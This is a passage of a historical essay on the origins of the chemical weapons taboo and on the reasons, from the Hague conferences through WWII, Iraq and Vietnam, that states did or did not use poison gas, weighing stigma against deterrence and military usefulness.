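| Stigma | Restraint holds | Restraint holds | Restraint holds if the norm covers them; otherwise more use | More use if leaders fear punishment; none if they feel aversion |
| Schelling's mutual limit | More use, apart from worry about precedent | Restraint holds | More use, since there is no bargain to protect | More use, if a secret breach leaves the limit standing |
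| Organisational culture | Depends on the army's habits | More use only if the army already favours gas | Depends on the army's habits | Little change |
| Inborn dread of poison | Restraint holds | Restraint holds | Restraint holds | Restraint holds |

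## Diplomatic texts and speeches: how poison gas became stigmatised

Both sides used gas for more than three years of the First World War, so if stigma held governments back later, its origin needs explaining. Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, tried to trace it in his 1995 article *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* and his 1997 book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*. He worked largely from conference records, parliamentary debates and newspapers, and concluded that the taboo owes a good deal to luck.

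### Genealogy as a method

Price took his method from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. Nietzsche held that the purpose a moral rule serves today does not reliably show how it began, and Price cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould to the same effect: "current utility may not be equated with historical origin." A genealogist therefore reads old debates in order, instead of assuming that people adopted a ban on gas for the benefits it brings. He looks for accidents, for people who gained from a particular wording, and for arguments that speakers once had to make and later took for granted. Price counts a claim as part of the norm when nobody disputes it in public any longer.

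Price drew on Foucault's interest in power. Rules of conduct also rank people, and those ranked lowest sometimes take over a rule and use it against the people who made it. Price found examples of both in the history of poison gas.

Price also separates "how" questions, about what a rule means to people, from "why" questions, about what caused an event. Genealogy suits "how" questions. Whether stigma prevented gas attacks is a "why" question, so his evidence bears on it only indirectly.

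### A ban on shells that nobody had

At the Hague in 1899, a subcommission on explosives discussed gas shells, which no army had. Price (2013) argues in *The World's Red Line* that this made the ban easy. The delegates wanted some agreements to show for a grandiose peace conference, and this one did not require them to give up any weapons.

The United States refused to join the 1899 Hague declaration against asphyxiating gas shells. Its naval delegate, the strategist Alfred Mahan, argued that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. He saw no sense in banning gas when everyone accepted sinking a ship at night and drowning hundreds of sailors. One member of the American commission complained that "a certain disposition has been observed to attach odium" to this position. Price reads the complaint as an early sign of a norm against gas, since refusing to renounce a weapon that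 did not yet exist already looked bad.

Price and Tannenwald suggest that this early start may do more than anything else to explain why the campaign against gas succeeded. But the same conference also banned the dropping of explosives from balloons "or by other new methods", four years before the first aeroplane flight. That ban ran for only five years, and several great powers stayed out when others renewed it in 1907. Bombing from the air became ordinary, so an early ban was evidently not enough. Price could fairly answer that diplomats let the balloon ban lapse but kept citing the one on gas. That answer, however, gives more of the credit to the people who revived the gas rule after the First World War.

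During the war itself, the Hague declaration delayed the use of some gas shells by a few months at best. The French and British at first held back shells containing phosgene and prussic acid, and France released the phosgene shells only when its position at Verdun looked critical in February 1916. In 1919 the director of the French chemical services claimed that France had waited until the Germans broke the letter of the declaration, but Price warns that postwar accounts like this should be read with caution.

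### The lobbies and the fear of the next war

After 1918, chemical manufacturers in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs against foreign competitors, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive peacetime budget cuts. Both had reason to tell the public that the next war would be a chemical one. In March 1921 a front-page headline in the New York Times read "War's Newest and Deadliest Weapon; 3 Drops of Poison Kill Any One They Touch". The story came from reports that the US Chemical Warfare Service had circulated.

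Opponents of gas repeated such stories as grounds for a ban, so for several years nobody with a public voice argued that gas was less dangerous than people had been told. Yet soldiers could protect themselves against gas better than against most other new weapons. By 1926, when the Geneva Protocol was before the US Senate, the lobbies had reversed their position. Members of the Chemical Warfare Service now gave much milder assessments of the danger, and the president of the American Chemical Society blamed the public's hostility to gas on hysteria and propaganda.

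Price and Tannenwald think that without this campaign, a ban might never have reached the international agenda. Zanders's study of League of Nations records makes that doubtful. In July 1920, Britain asked the League's military advisers about gas. The officers replied that it was cruel, "though not more so than certain other methods commonly employed", but that using it on civilians would be "barbarous and inexcusable". They also admitted that nobody could keep gas within a fixed area.

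Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who had helped to found the League, used that admission against them. He argued that if gas spread and aircraft could carry it, cities were in danger. He won support for a committee of inquiry, which consulted chemists and bacteriologists and reported in 1924 that nobody had found a way to protect civilians. Writers on air power such as the Italian general Giulio Douhet were recommending chemical bombing. Fear of air attack would probably have kept gas on the agenda even without the lobbies, though they made the fear worse. Price adds that gas had reached few civilians during the war, so most people had not had the chance to get used to it.

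### Washington, 1921–22

The United States invited the main naval powers to Washington to discuss arms limits, and a subcommittee of experts considered gas. It concluded that governments could not stop research, and that industry used several of the war gases too widely for limits on production to work. It thought the only practical restriction was to protect cities and other large groups of civilians, as with high explosives. General Amos Fries of the Chemical Warfare Service gave much the same advice.

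Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State and chair of the conference, proposed an absolute ban instead. Price and Tannenwald present this as a politician overruling the experts, and he did overrule the subcommittee. But Zanders shows that Hughes had other advice. The American delegation's advisory committee had condemned chemical warfare as "abhorrent to civilization" and classed it with poisoning wells and spreading disease. At Hughes's request, Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, drafted a resolution based on that committee's opinion.

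Root wrote that the civilised world had "justly condemned" gas, and that most civilised powers had already signed treaties against it. This overstated the existing agreement. The 1899 declaration covered only projectiles, and armies had ignored it for most of the war. The Treaty of Versailles imposed its ban on a defeated Germany. But Root's wording made the resolution easy to accept, because the other delegations could see it as restating an old rule and knew it would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. Hughes was ready to settle for the experts' weaker limit if he met stiff opposition, but he met none. The US Senate approved the treaty without dissent, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), but French objections to the submarine clauses kept it from taking effect.

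The treaty that banned gas also outlawed submarine attacks on merchant ships, and later agreements repeated restrictions of that kind. In the Second World War the main navies sank merchant ships on an enormous scale anyway. Both bans had the same authors and made the same appeal to civilised opinion, so solemn language cannot explain why the ban on gas succeeded. If gas had little military value, the difference is easy to explain, because navies needed submarines and armies could manage without gas. Price would have to answer that the campaign of the 1920s made people dread gas in a way they never dreaded submarines.

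### Geneva, 1925

At the arms-trade conference that produced the Geneva Protocol, the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (The Trench, 2015) quotes the expert evidence the delegates considered, including advice from André Mayer, a French professor, that making war gases differed very little from making pharmaceuticals. The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test now addresses this difficulty. Countries without a chemical industry objected that an export ban would leave them defenceless against neighbours who had one. General de Marinis of Italy, reporting for the military committee, called a trade ban illusory and said the only real solution was a universal promise not to use gas.

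The conference's lawyers could not agree that international law already prohibited gas warfare. About two weeks after they reported this, a Swiss delegate, Colonel Lohner, urged the conference to declare that the law did prohibit it. Burton proposed reusing the article from Washington, and the delegates agreed. At Poland's insistence, they extended the ban to germ warfare.

Price and Tannenwald stress that diplomats by then condemned gas because earlier diplomats had condemned it. The Geneva minutes support this, since the delegates repeated Root's claim about the civilised world almost word for word although their own lawyers doubted it. But the minutes also show a practical motive that Price's emphasis on accident tends to obscure. The delegates had tried and failed to control the trade, and a ban on use was the only remaining measure that treated countries with strong and weak chemical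 industries alike.

### How governments stopped calling gas humane

When Germany began using chlorine in 1915, it defended gas as no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Price observes that defenders of gas in these years constantly compared it with high explosives, while its critics rarely did. The comparison had some basis, because most gas casualties survived.

The same defence reappeared in the United States in 1926. The American Legion, the main veterans' organisation, called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". Senator David Reed complained that the Geneva Protocol would stop the United States from using it against "the next savage race with which we find ourselves in war". He argued that American troops would have to shoot and bayonet such enemies instead of blinding them for an hour and disarming them. Others argued that no ban would work and that holding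 gas was the best deterrent, according to *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*. Senators blocked the Protocol.

When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, its government no longer argued that gas was merciful. It pointed instead to atrocities that it accused Ethiopian forces of committing. Iraq denied using gas against Iran until the last year of their war. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted it in July 1988, but he did not claim that gas was merciful either. Iraq's leaders said that they supported the general rule against gas and had broken it to defend their territory.

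Price and Tannenwald take this change as evidence that the norm had grown stronger. Reed attacked its foundation, for if gas is no crueller than shrapnel, there is little reason to single it out. The Iraqis accepted the norm and asked for an exception. In BackStory's radio interview *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price adds that Iraq's earlier denials of the attacks also helped to mark the use of gas as aberrant.

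The humane defence might also have disappeared for other reasons. It depended on the low death rate of the older gases, but Iraq had nerve agents, which are far deadlier. Iraq had also used gas on Kurdish villages, and diplomats could not plausibly have called that humane. The defence did not disappear completely, because American officials still described tear gas in Vietnam as a humane alternative to bullets and shells. But they also insisted that the ban did not cover tear gas, which suggests that by the 1960s they preferred not to call a weapon chemical while defending it.

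### The "civilised" and the rest

The Hague declaration bound its signatories only in wars among themselves, a limit Price considers significant. In the nineteenth century, European states came to regard taking part in the laws of war as a qualification for being civilised, so a ban on gas became one of the marks of a civilised country. That made it harder for these states to use gas against one another, but left people outside this group less protected.

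Britain's behaviour in the 1930s is a clear example. In 1936 British diplomats investigated rumours that both sides in the Spanish Civil War might use gas, and warned of grave consequences. Britain barely responded to reports of Japanese gas attacks in China. Winston Churchill had drawn the distinction bluntly in 1919, when as war minister he wrote that he strongly favoured using gas on "uncivilised tribes" (quoted in Horschig and Tezcür 2021, *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims*). In the same memo he wrote that the gases need not be deadly and might save lives, combining contempt with a claim of mercy, as Reed did seven years later.

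Italy used the language of civilisation as well. Price and Tannenwald quote an Italian claim that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". Price's footnotes appear to trace it to the newspaper Giornale d'Italia in July 1935, three months before the invasion. If so, it was an argument for the war in general, and is weaker evidence about gas than its place in their chapter suggests. Aziz's remark in 1988 is better evidence. He told Western critics, "You are living on a civilized continent", and implied that other standards applied where he lived.

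Horschig and Tezcür think this hierarchy has outlasted the colonial period, and they find Price too optimistic about the norm. They note that the United States knew in the 1960s that Egypt was dropping phosgene and mustard gas on Yemen, but left the criticism to a minor agency. By their own account, though, Washington also held back because it was using herbicides in Vietnam and did not want a debate. They add that no state has used chemical weapons on the citizens of a Western country in war since 1918, and infer that governments feared the international reaction. But many Western countries could also have retaliated in kind, so the pattern of victims fits a hierarchy of military power about as well as a hierarchy of sympathy.

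By the 1980s American politicians were calling chemical weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb" as a warning about poor countries. Arab governments used the comparison to argue that gas, as a weapon of mass destruction, should be negotiated together with nuclear weapons, which Israel was widely believed to have. They made this argument at an international conference in Paris in January 1989. Several refused to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same grounds, and Egypt still has not joined it.

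Price and Tannenwald see this as the kind of reversal Foucault described, in which the weaker side takes over a rule and uses it to accuse the stronger. They argue that it helped the norm, because Arab diplomats were condemning more weapons and did not defend the use of gas. That is true of use, but for years the linkage weakened the norm against possession by giving governments a respectable reason to keep stockpiles. Price thinks the attempted reversal has failed. In the early twentieth century people feared chemical weapons as arms of the powerful, but holding them now marks a state as a pariah, and most of the governments that held out have since joined the treaty.

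### An older horror of poison

In *Origins of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* (2014), Catherine Jefferson looks for the roots of the norm in an aversion to poison that long predates the Hague conferences. In her account, modern treaties gave this aversion legal form. McLeish, Spelling and Balmer likewise describe a taboo on poison that is cross-cultural and millennia old, although legal limits date only from the nineteenth century. *The development of the norm against the use of poison* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion from imagery in Western literature and from military manuals, which treat poisoning as conduct unfit for a soldier. Because these explanations are cultural, some of the objections to the idea of an inborn dread do not apply to them.

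Some of Price's own material supports them. During the Crimean War the British rejected a proposal to send choking smoke from ships, on the grounds that no honourable combatant could use it. In 1899 the delegates at The Hague banned poison and poisoned weapons with no real discussion, as if the reasons were obvious. The American advisory committee drew on the same feeling in 1922 when it compared gas to poisoned wells.

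However, many people, at least in 1915–18, did not regard gas as poison in the old dishonourable sense. The delegates of 1899 had dealt with poison and gas shells separately, and Mahan had compared the shells to torpedoes. Armies that would have thought it dishonourable to poison a well adopted gas within months of Ypres, though *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox, 2020) describes them as doing so with distaste. One organisation of men who had lived through gas warfare called it humane.

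The two histories are compatible if the taboo on poison gave campaigners a vocabulary to use against gas and the events of 1899 to 1925 determined whether they succeeded. This would help explain why gas became stigmatised and the submarine did not. It would also mean that luck mattered less than Price suggests, because campaigners who could call a weapon poison started with an advantage. Even the older taboo may have owed something to self-interest. Price cites a 1968 study for the US government which argued that the rule against poison entered international law mainly because medieval monarchs feared that rivals would poison their food.

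### What speeches can prove

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public statements, and people say in public what is useful to them. The delegates at Washington condemned gas partly because they thought doing so would change little. The Chemical Warfare Service described gas as terrifying in 1921 but as moderate in 1926, when its interests had changed. A sceptic can accept everything Price reports about the language and still doubt that it ever stopped a general from using gas.

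A government's need to deny or excuse using a weapon is evidence that the weapon is stigmatised. Governments do not normally deny using artillery. Iraq denied its gas attacks for years at the risk of being caught lying, so its leaders must have expected an admission to harm them. Part of the harm they expected was commercial, because Western governments had begun to restrict sales of precursor chemicals. But those restrictions were themselves a reaction to gas, and governments imposed nothing similar in response to conventional shelling.

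The reply does not fully support Price's argument. Iraq's denials are evidence that its leaders feared punishment by outsiders, but not that they felt any aversion to gas, and the fear was too weak to stop the attacks. A norm can thus become stronger in what governments say while doing little to restrain them.

Price acknowledges that people in developing countries have said privately that death by gas is no worse than death by bullet or fire, although their governments do not say so officially. If people kept defending gas as no less humane than other weapons in private, the disappearance of that argument from speeches mostly reflects what speakers thought their audience would accept, and reveals only a little about what they believed.

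Price and Tannenwald think the interwar bans would probably have failed without the Hague declaration. They can show from the minutes that diplomats kept citing it, but not that diplomats would have found no other precedent.

It is even harder to tell from speeches when stigma began to restrain governments, because restraint also produced stigma. At a Senate hearing on Iraq in June 1990, someone remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them. Nobody in the room knew why Germany had held back, and one speaker said only, "We do know it did not happen." Price regards this kind of argument as a major support for the taboo, whatever Germany's reasons were. If gas became more shameful because it was not used in the Second World War, the strength of the stigma in 1990 is poor evidence that stigma restrained governments in 1940.

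## Government records: why armies that had gas did not use it

Ministers and officers in the Second World War argued about gas in minutes, staff papers and private letters, often more bluntly than diplomats did in public. The United States produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents during the war, Germany about 70,000, Britain about 40,000 and Japan about 7,500, according to the historian Barton Bernstein's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985). The German total included roughly 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent that no Allied army had.

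### Britain and Germany

In May 1942 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, feared that German troops would use gas on the Red Army. He announced on the radio that Britain would treat such an attack as an attack on itself and would reply with gas from the air. The threat was believable because Britain and France had answered gas with gas in 1915. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that the French generals made that decision largely without the politicians. The Soviet Union had a large chemical programme of its own, but its aircraft could not reach German cities. Churchill's pledge added the British bomber force, which could. *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* (The National Interest, 2017) suggests that the pledge may have saved untold numbers of Soviet soldiers, but bases this on the mistaken claim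 that the Soviet Union had no chemical programme.

Churchill had no moral objection to using gas first. In 1940, when Britain expected a German invasion, he told his cabinet that Britain should not hesitate to use gas on its own beaches. When the head of the army proposed the same thing that June, an officer on his staff objected that such a break with British principles would make some people wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill had the preparations made anyway, so Britain refrained from using gas that summer partly because the Germans never landed.

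In July 1944, with German V-1 flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military advisers for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He was considering drenching the cities of the Ruhr with it, but only in a life-or-death crisis or if it would shorten the war by a year. He told them it was absurd to consider morality, since everyone had used gas in the First World War and everyone now bombed cities.

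Churchill's advisers recommended against using gas. They thought gas raids would divert aircraft from ordinary bombing, which was more effective, and would not decide the war. They also thought Germany would probably retaliate against England, and perhaps against Allied prisoners. Churchill was not convinced, but he gave way, complaining in private that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

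The recorded reasons for not using gas were its low military value and fear of retaliation. Churchill's advisers raised no moral objections, but he had told them beforehand that he would not listen to any, so their silence is weak evidence that they had no scruples.

The German side is harder to document because Hitler left no clear statement of his reasons and much of the evidence comes from men who spoke after the defeat. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, lists several causes. When the war began, many of the newest agents were not yet in a form the army could deliver. Germany then won its early campaigns without gas, and a growing shortage of raw materials made gas an even lower priority. The armed forces also feared Allied retaliation.

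Fear of retaliation is the main explanation in the later testimony. Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, said at the Nuremberg trials that the army depended on horses for its supplies, and that a gas attack would have crippled them. Otto Ambros, a chemist whose firm made the nerve agents, exaggerated the Allies' ability to retaliate when he spoke to Hitler. General Hermann Ochsner, who had headed the chemical troops, wrote in a postwar history for the US Army that Allied air power had made gas too risky by 1944. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told the Nuremberg judges that some of Hitler's political associates wanted to use gas in autumn 1944, but that the soldiers thought the idea insane because German cities had no protection.

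These men had reasons to present themselves as sensible, and their American audience was ready to believe that American strength had deterred them. Their accounts still fit the military situation. One American chemical-warfare expert later concluded that German gas on the Normandy beaches could have delayed the invasion by six months. But Germany had few bombers left by then, as The National Interest's *Chemical Weapons* points out, while the Allies could bomb Germany almost at will. The article adds that German leaders did not know that they alone had nerve agents. If so, they overestimated the Allies' ability to retaliate in kind, which helped to restrain them.

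Bernstein suggests that Hitler's own gassing in 1918 may also have been one reason Germany did not use gas in battle. Nobody can prove or disprove this, but Hitler's regime murdered people with gas in camps, so he had no general horror of it.

The Allies' preparations risked provoking a German gas attack, because stocks held for retaliation look much like stocks held for attack. In December 1943 German bombers sank ships in the Italian port of Bari, including one secretly loaded with 2,000 American mustard bombs. The gas injured hundreds of servicemen and killed 83. The Allies hid the cause because they feared Germany would expect a gas attack and strike first. A few months later British chiefs worried that General Eisenhower's use of white phosphorus against troops would breach the Geneva Protocol and give Germany an excuse to use gas. He refused to change his plans, and Germany did not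 respond with gas.

### Japan's two policies

Japanese orders are better evidence than German recollections because officers issued them at the time. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to let the army's commander in southern China use gas. A year later, as troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army chief of staff expressly forbade it. An extract in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan’s Biochemical Warfare* (2005) infers that Tokyo did not want to provoke Western countries that could reply in kind, and adds that American gas stocks kept Japan from using gas on Western forces through the end of the war.

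Fear of retaliation can explain the difference between the two orders, but a general aversion to gas cannot, because both orders came from the same high command within a year. A rule that protected Westerners but not Chinese, as in Price's account of the "civilised" and the rest, can also explain it, although it would be odd for Japan, which had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, to protect Westerners out of respect.

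In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt tried to extend deterrence to China by warning that if Japan went on using gas there, the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure". More reports of gas attacks arrived and he did nothing. Bernstein writes that Roosevelt and his advisers correctly attributed these attacks to local commanders. The order of 1940 makes that reading doubtful, and *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* describes extensive use and says that the emperor himself ordered gas weapons to be deployed. The United States had a legal and public justification for using gas but did not use it, which is hard to explain if fear of retaliation was the only reason for its restraint.

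### The United States against Japan

The American decision not to use gas on the Pacific islands, which Price and Tannenwald cite, is the hardest case to explain by deterrence. Japanese troops there fought from caves and tunnels, and Japan could hardly have retaliated with gas.

American law allowed the use of gas, because the Senate had never approved the Geneva Protocol, which banned it. Soon after Pearl Harbor, Secretary of State Cordell Hull wanted the government to announce that it would still observe the ban. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, objected that a promise would start a public argument, delay production and make America look weak. He thought "the only deterrent is fear of our retaliation" and preferred to say nothing. Roosevelt issued public warnings anyway, and in June 1943 he declared that the United States would under no circumstances use gas unless its enemies did so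 first.

The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service grew from about 500 soldiers and $1.5 million a year in the mid-1930s to more than 60,000 employees and a billion dollars in 1942. Some of the money paid for smoke, flamethrowers and incendiary bombs because, according to *Chemicals in Combat*, the army's official history, the service had to make itself useful in a war without gas.

In December 1943, after the battle for Tarawa had cost more than 3,400 American casualties in four days, the chief of the Chemical Warfare Service, General William Porter, asked the army to use gas in the Pacific. He said that Japan could not retaliate and that gas would save American lives. General Thomas Handy of the Operations Division refused because this might give Germany an excuse to use gas against the coming landings in France, where the Allies had far more to lose.

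So deterrence did operate in the Pacific, through the threat of retaliation in Europe. The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon examined the war as a test of deterrence in *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (1984). In *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* (1996), he argues that American policy reflected the alliance that controlled it. Before the war, American officers could assume that they alone would decide whether to start using gas. Once the United States had allies, an American gas attack on a Japanese island could have brought retaliation against a British city.

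In early 1945, after heavy losses on Iwo Jima, the army chief of staff, General George Marshall, wanted to use gas on Okinawa before the landing. He later said the main obstacle was British fear that Germany, in its last weeks, might retaliate in Europe. There is no record that he took the idea to Roosevelt, who died in April.

Germany's surrender on 8 May removed that obstacle. General Joseph Stilwell soon recommended gas for the invasion of Japan and wrote that by attacking only military targets the army could avoid "the stigma of using it on the civilian population". On 29 May Marshall proposed to Stimson that the army sicken the last defenders with gas, perhaps mustard, and argued that it was "no less inhumane than phosphorus and flame throwers". General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in the Pacific, saw no reason to wait.

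In June the Operations Division argued in a paper that gas would save American lives and that Japan could retaliate only to a limited extent, mostly against Chinese and other civilians on the mainland. The division conceded that American first use would weaken moral restraints, but it expected enemies to use gas in the next war whatever America did. It also expected "a program of education" to win over the public, whose support for using gas had been rising.

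Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, opposed the plan. In 1944 he had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare would "violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". On 20 June 1945 he sharply reminded Marshall that Roosevelt had ruled out first use. Bernstein found no recorded replies from the heads of the navy and the army air forces, and both services had earlier judged gas a poor substitute for explosives. Marshall apparently never took the plan to Harry Truman, the new president. A briefing paper for the Potsdam conference in July, the month before Japan surrendered, noted only that the chiefs had discussed it informally, that the Allies might object and that any decision should be made at the highest level.

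The period without deterrence therefore lasted only about fourteen weeks, from 8 May to 15 August 1945, and the invasion of Japan's home islands was not due until November. Nobody in Washington had to decide on gas in that time, so it is wrong to say that the United States considered using it on a helpless enemy and refused. Bernstein thinks the loss of prestige would have outweighed the military gain in mid-1945, but that Truman might have agreed to use gas if the fighting had continued into winter.

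The stigma against gas had practical effects. Roosevelt's pledge meant that using gas first would reverse national policy, which required the president's approval and probably the Allies' as well, whereas Marshall needed no such permission to use flamethrowers. The pledge also gave Leahy a document to cite against using gas.

### When soldiers' lives are on the other side

In *Unthinkable and Tragic* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Dolan suggests why Marshall, who wanted to keep the atomic bomb away from civilians if he could, recommended gas so readily. Psychologists have found that people treat some values as sacred and refuse even to consider trading them for ordinary ones, such as money. But when people must choose between two sacred values, every option betrays one of them, so they stop refusing and begin to weigh the options.

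In Dolan's reading, a taboo on gas can restrain a leader as long as gas offers only convenience or a faster advance. When gas could save the lives of the leader's own soldiers, the taboo stops restraining that leader, though it may survive in society at large. In the earlier inequality, the leader's aversion to gas shrinks when the gain is lives saved.

The American papers fit this well. Porter, Marshall, the Operations Division and John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, all based their arguments on American casualties. Leahy seems to be an exception, but he thought blockade and bombing could defeat Japan without an invasion, so he may have seen no conflict between sparing soldiers and refusing gas.

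The theory needs evidence that these men once felt the taboo, and there is little for Marshall. When he later recalled the Okinawa plan, he never mentioned that gas was inhumane, and he would have written the same memos if he had always seen it as one weapon among others. Tarawa did not change Handy's mind either. He rejected Porter's argument that gas would save American lives on strategic grounds. Dolan's account is best at explaining how a reluctant leader could change his mind. Roosevelt would have been the test case, but he died before the question reached him.

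### Submarines, cities and gas

Like Price and Tannenwald, the historian Richard Overy asks why fear of retaliation deterred the use of gas but not the bombing of cities. In *Holding Their Breath*, a EuropeNow review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy, he also notes that there has been little research on the motives of the Axis governments.

Legro's book *Cooperation Under Fire* addresses the same puzzle by comparing three limits that the powers had in place when they entered the war, only one of which lasted.

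| Limit | Rule before the war | What happened | Habits of the armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines must not sink merchant ships without first making the crews safe | London Protocol of 1936, which Germany had accepted | Germany dropped it within months, Britain partly in 1940, and the United States on its first day at war | Germany's submarine arm trained to attack shipping; Britain's navy centred on its battle fleet |
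| Bombers should spare cities | Draft rules of 1923, which never became a treaty | Britain and Germany largely kept to it against each other until 1940 | Britain's air force believed that bombing could win a war |
| No first use of gas | Geneva Protocol of 1925 | Held between the main powers in Europe | Most armies saw gas as a hindrance to the war they planned |

The limit on submarine warfare failed even though it was detailed and widely accepted, which again counts against the strength of the rule against gas as the explanation for restraint. Military advantage doesn't explain it any better. Britain began bombing German cities when Germany had the stronger air force and could retaliate more heavily. In 1940 Britain expected a landing on its beaches, where gas promised a real gain, yet its army had prepared little for using it.

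Legro finds that organisational culture predicts the pattern better. Armed forces broke the limits that hindered their preferred way of fighting and kept the others. Culture also shaped what officers noticed and prepared for, so a service could push its government into breaking a limit. On the first day of the war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia despite orders to spare passenger ships.

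The records of the gas debates support him in places. The British planners of 1944 rejected gas because it would divert aircraft from ordinary bombing. Admiral Ernest King, head of the US Navy, believed that no chemical matched high explosive "hit for hit and pound for pound". The American air force turned down a plan to spray Japanese rice fields with mustard gas because it preferred to keep bombing cities.

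King may have been right, though, that gas was inferior. An organisation's belief to that effect counts as culture only if the facts did not force it, and they may have forced it on a navy with plenty of explosives. Legro looks for culture in manuals and exercises from before the war, to avoid inferring it from the fact that gas was not used. But if stigma kept armies unprepared, as Price and Tannenwald argue, culture may only have transmitted that stigma.

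Legro's theory also has trouble explaining 1945. Cultures change slowly, but the US Army's staff went from refusing Porter to backing Marshall in eighteen months, once Germany was out of the war and casualties had risen. The lower risk of retaliation and the greater expected gain explain this change more simply. Legro's later account of Germany also leaves room for causes that have little to do with culture, such as shortages and agents that could not be delivered.

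### Iraq in 1991

Iraq still had mustard and sarin when an American-led coalition attacked in January 1991 to drive it out of Kuwait, but it used none against coalition troops.

The usual explanation for why Iraq did not use gas in the 1991 Gulf War is an American threat. Shortly before the war, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in words vague enough to imply a nuclear response. The National Interest credits this warning with deterring Iraq, and Aziz later told United Nations inspectors that Iraq had understood it as a nuclear threat. American officials had in fact all but ruled out nuclear weapons, as Price and Tannenwald note. If the threat worked, it was because Iraq misjudged American intentions, much as Hitler had misjudged the Allies' chemical capabilities.

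The same American message also threatened terrible consequences if Iraq destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, but Iraqi troops still set fire to hundreds of wells. Sceptics point out that gas offered Iraq little, because coalition soldiers had masks and suits, air attacks had wrecked Iraqi communications and supply, and the ground war lasted only about a hundred hours.

Another reading is that Saddam Hussein was saving his chemical warheads to protect his rule. Iraqi officials told the inspectors that commanders had authority to fire them if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. The coalition stopped far short of the capital and never posed the threat he had prepared for.

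Of the main explanations, moral aversion has the least support. In March 1991, days after the ceasefire, Iraqi helicopters dropped sarin bombs on Shia rebels, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after 2003. Like Japan, Iraq used gas on a weak enemy after refraining from using it against a strong one. The rebels had neither gas nor masks, so either fear of retaliation or the lower military usefulness of gas against a strong enemy could explain the difference.

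### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

By 1968 the United States held close to 40,000 tons of chemical agents, but it used no lethal gas in Vietnam. In *Norms, Military Utility, and the Use/Non-use of Weapons*, Martin (2016) draws on government files to trace the US decisions to use the tear gas CS and herbicides there.

She borrows a distinction between two ways of reasoning: officials may weigh an action's benefits and harms, or they may ask whether it is the kind of thing people like them do. In almost every paper she found, officials reason in the first way. In November 1961 the Pentagon told President Kennedy that the problem was to weigh the effects of spraying plants in Vietnam against foreign disapproval. The State Department expected a fierce communist propaganda campaign but thought the military benefit outweighed it. Kennedy approved a limited trial to clear vegetation along key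 routes, and a year later a trial of crop destruction.

Even the doubters accepted that military need could justify defoliants. Edward Murrow, the former broadcaster who ran the US Information Agency, objected to using food as a weapon of war, but he began his memo by conceding that the United States had to use defoliants if it would win with them and lose without them.

Martin concludes that military usefulness decided the matter, and that the norm mattered mainly because breaking it would do political damage. American officials also thought they could limit that damage. They said "weed killers" and avoided the term "chemical warfare". In 1964 the American command for the Pacific suggested that South Vietnam use CS on rioters first, so that it could say it was treating its enemies no worse than its own people. This resembles the "program of education" of 1945. In both cases officials took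 seriously the stigma that other people attached to chemical weapons, and treated it as a public relations problem.

Scrutiny faded once commanders had approval to use CS and herbicides. Officials claimed that CS was humane, but soldiers soon used it to drive people out of tunnels and to make ordinary weapons more deadly, a shift that *Chemical Warfare during the Vietnam War* also traces. By the middle of 1969, American forces had used about 13.7 million pounds of it. Some officials doubted that the herbicides worked, because bare trunks still gave cover for an ambush. Trials never settled the question, but commanders kept asking for more, and the burden of proof fell on the critics.

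The evidence that officials required little proof weakens Martin's conclusion. If they kept using agents whose usefulness nobody had established, then belief in their usefulness, or momentum, mattered more than usefulness itself. The norm also did more than add a disadvantage for officials to weigh. Walt Rostow, an adviser to Kennedy, told him that he had to decide on a weed killer personally because it was "a kind of chemical warfare". The case is also an easy one for her theory, as she accepts critics may say, because the United States used both kinds of agent. She argues that lethal gas, which it did not use, had no value in that war, but the debates she follows in detail are about the two kinds it did use.

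### Options that never reached paper

Martin argues that officials could write in moral terms when they wanted to, even if staff papers tend to favour practical arguments whatever their writers feel. She cites an American policy paper of 1958 that called preventive war unacceptable. Leahy's protests and the British officer's objection of 1940 also suggest that an official who thought gas was wrong in itself could say so, at least when his superior had not told him to leave morality out.

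Bernstein reports that Roosevelt's known opposition to gas kept some planners from seriously considering it, and so from writing the proposals that might have pressed him to reconsider. Stigma, or at least Roosevelt's version of it, thus restrained the army. Such restraint leaves almost no trace in the records, and historians can usually see it only when someone like Porter ignores it.

If historians find no serious proposal to use sarin in Vietnam, the taboo may have been so strong that nobody raised the idea. But officers do not write memos about weapons they think useless, so they may equally have thought that sarin would not help.

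## Statistical studies of chemical weapons use in wars

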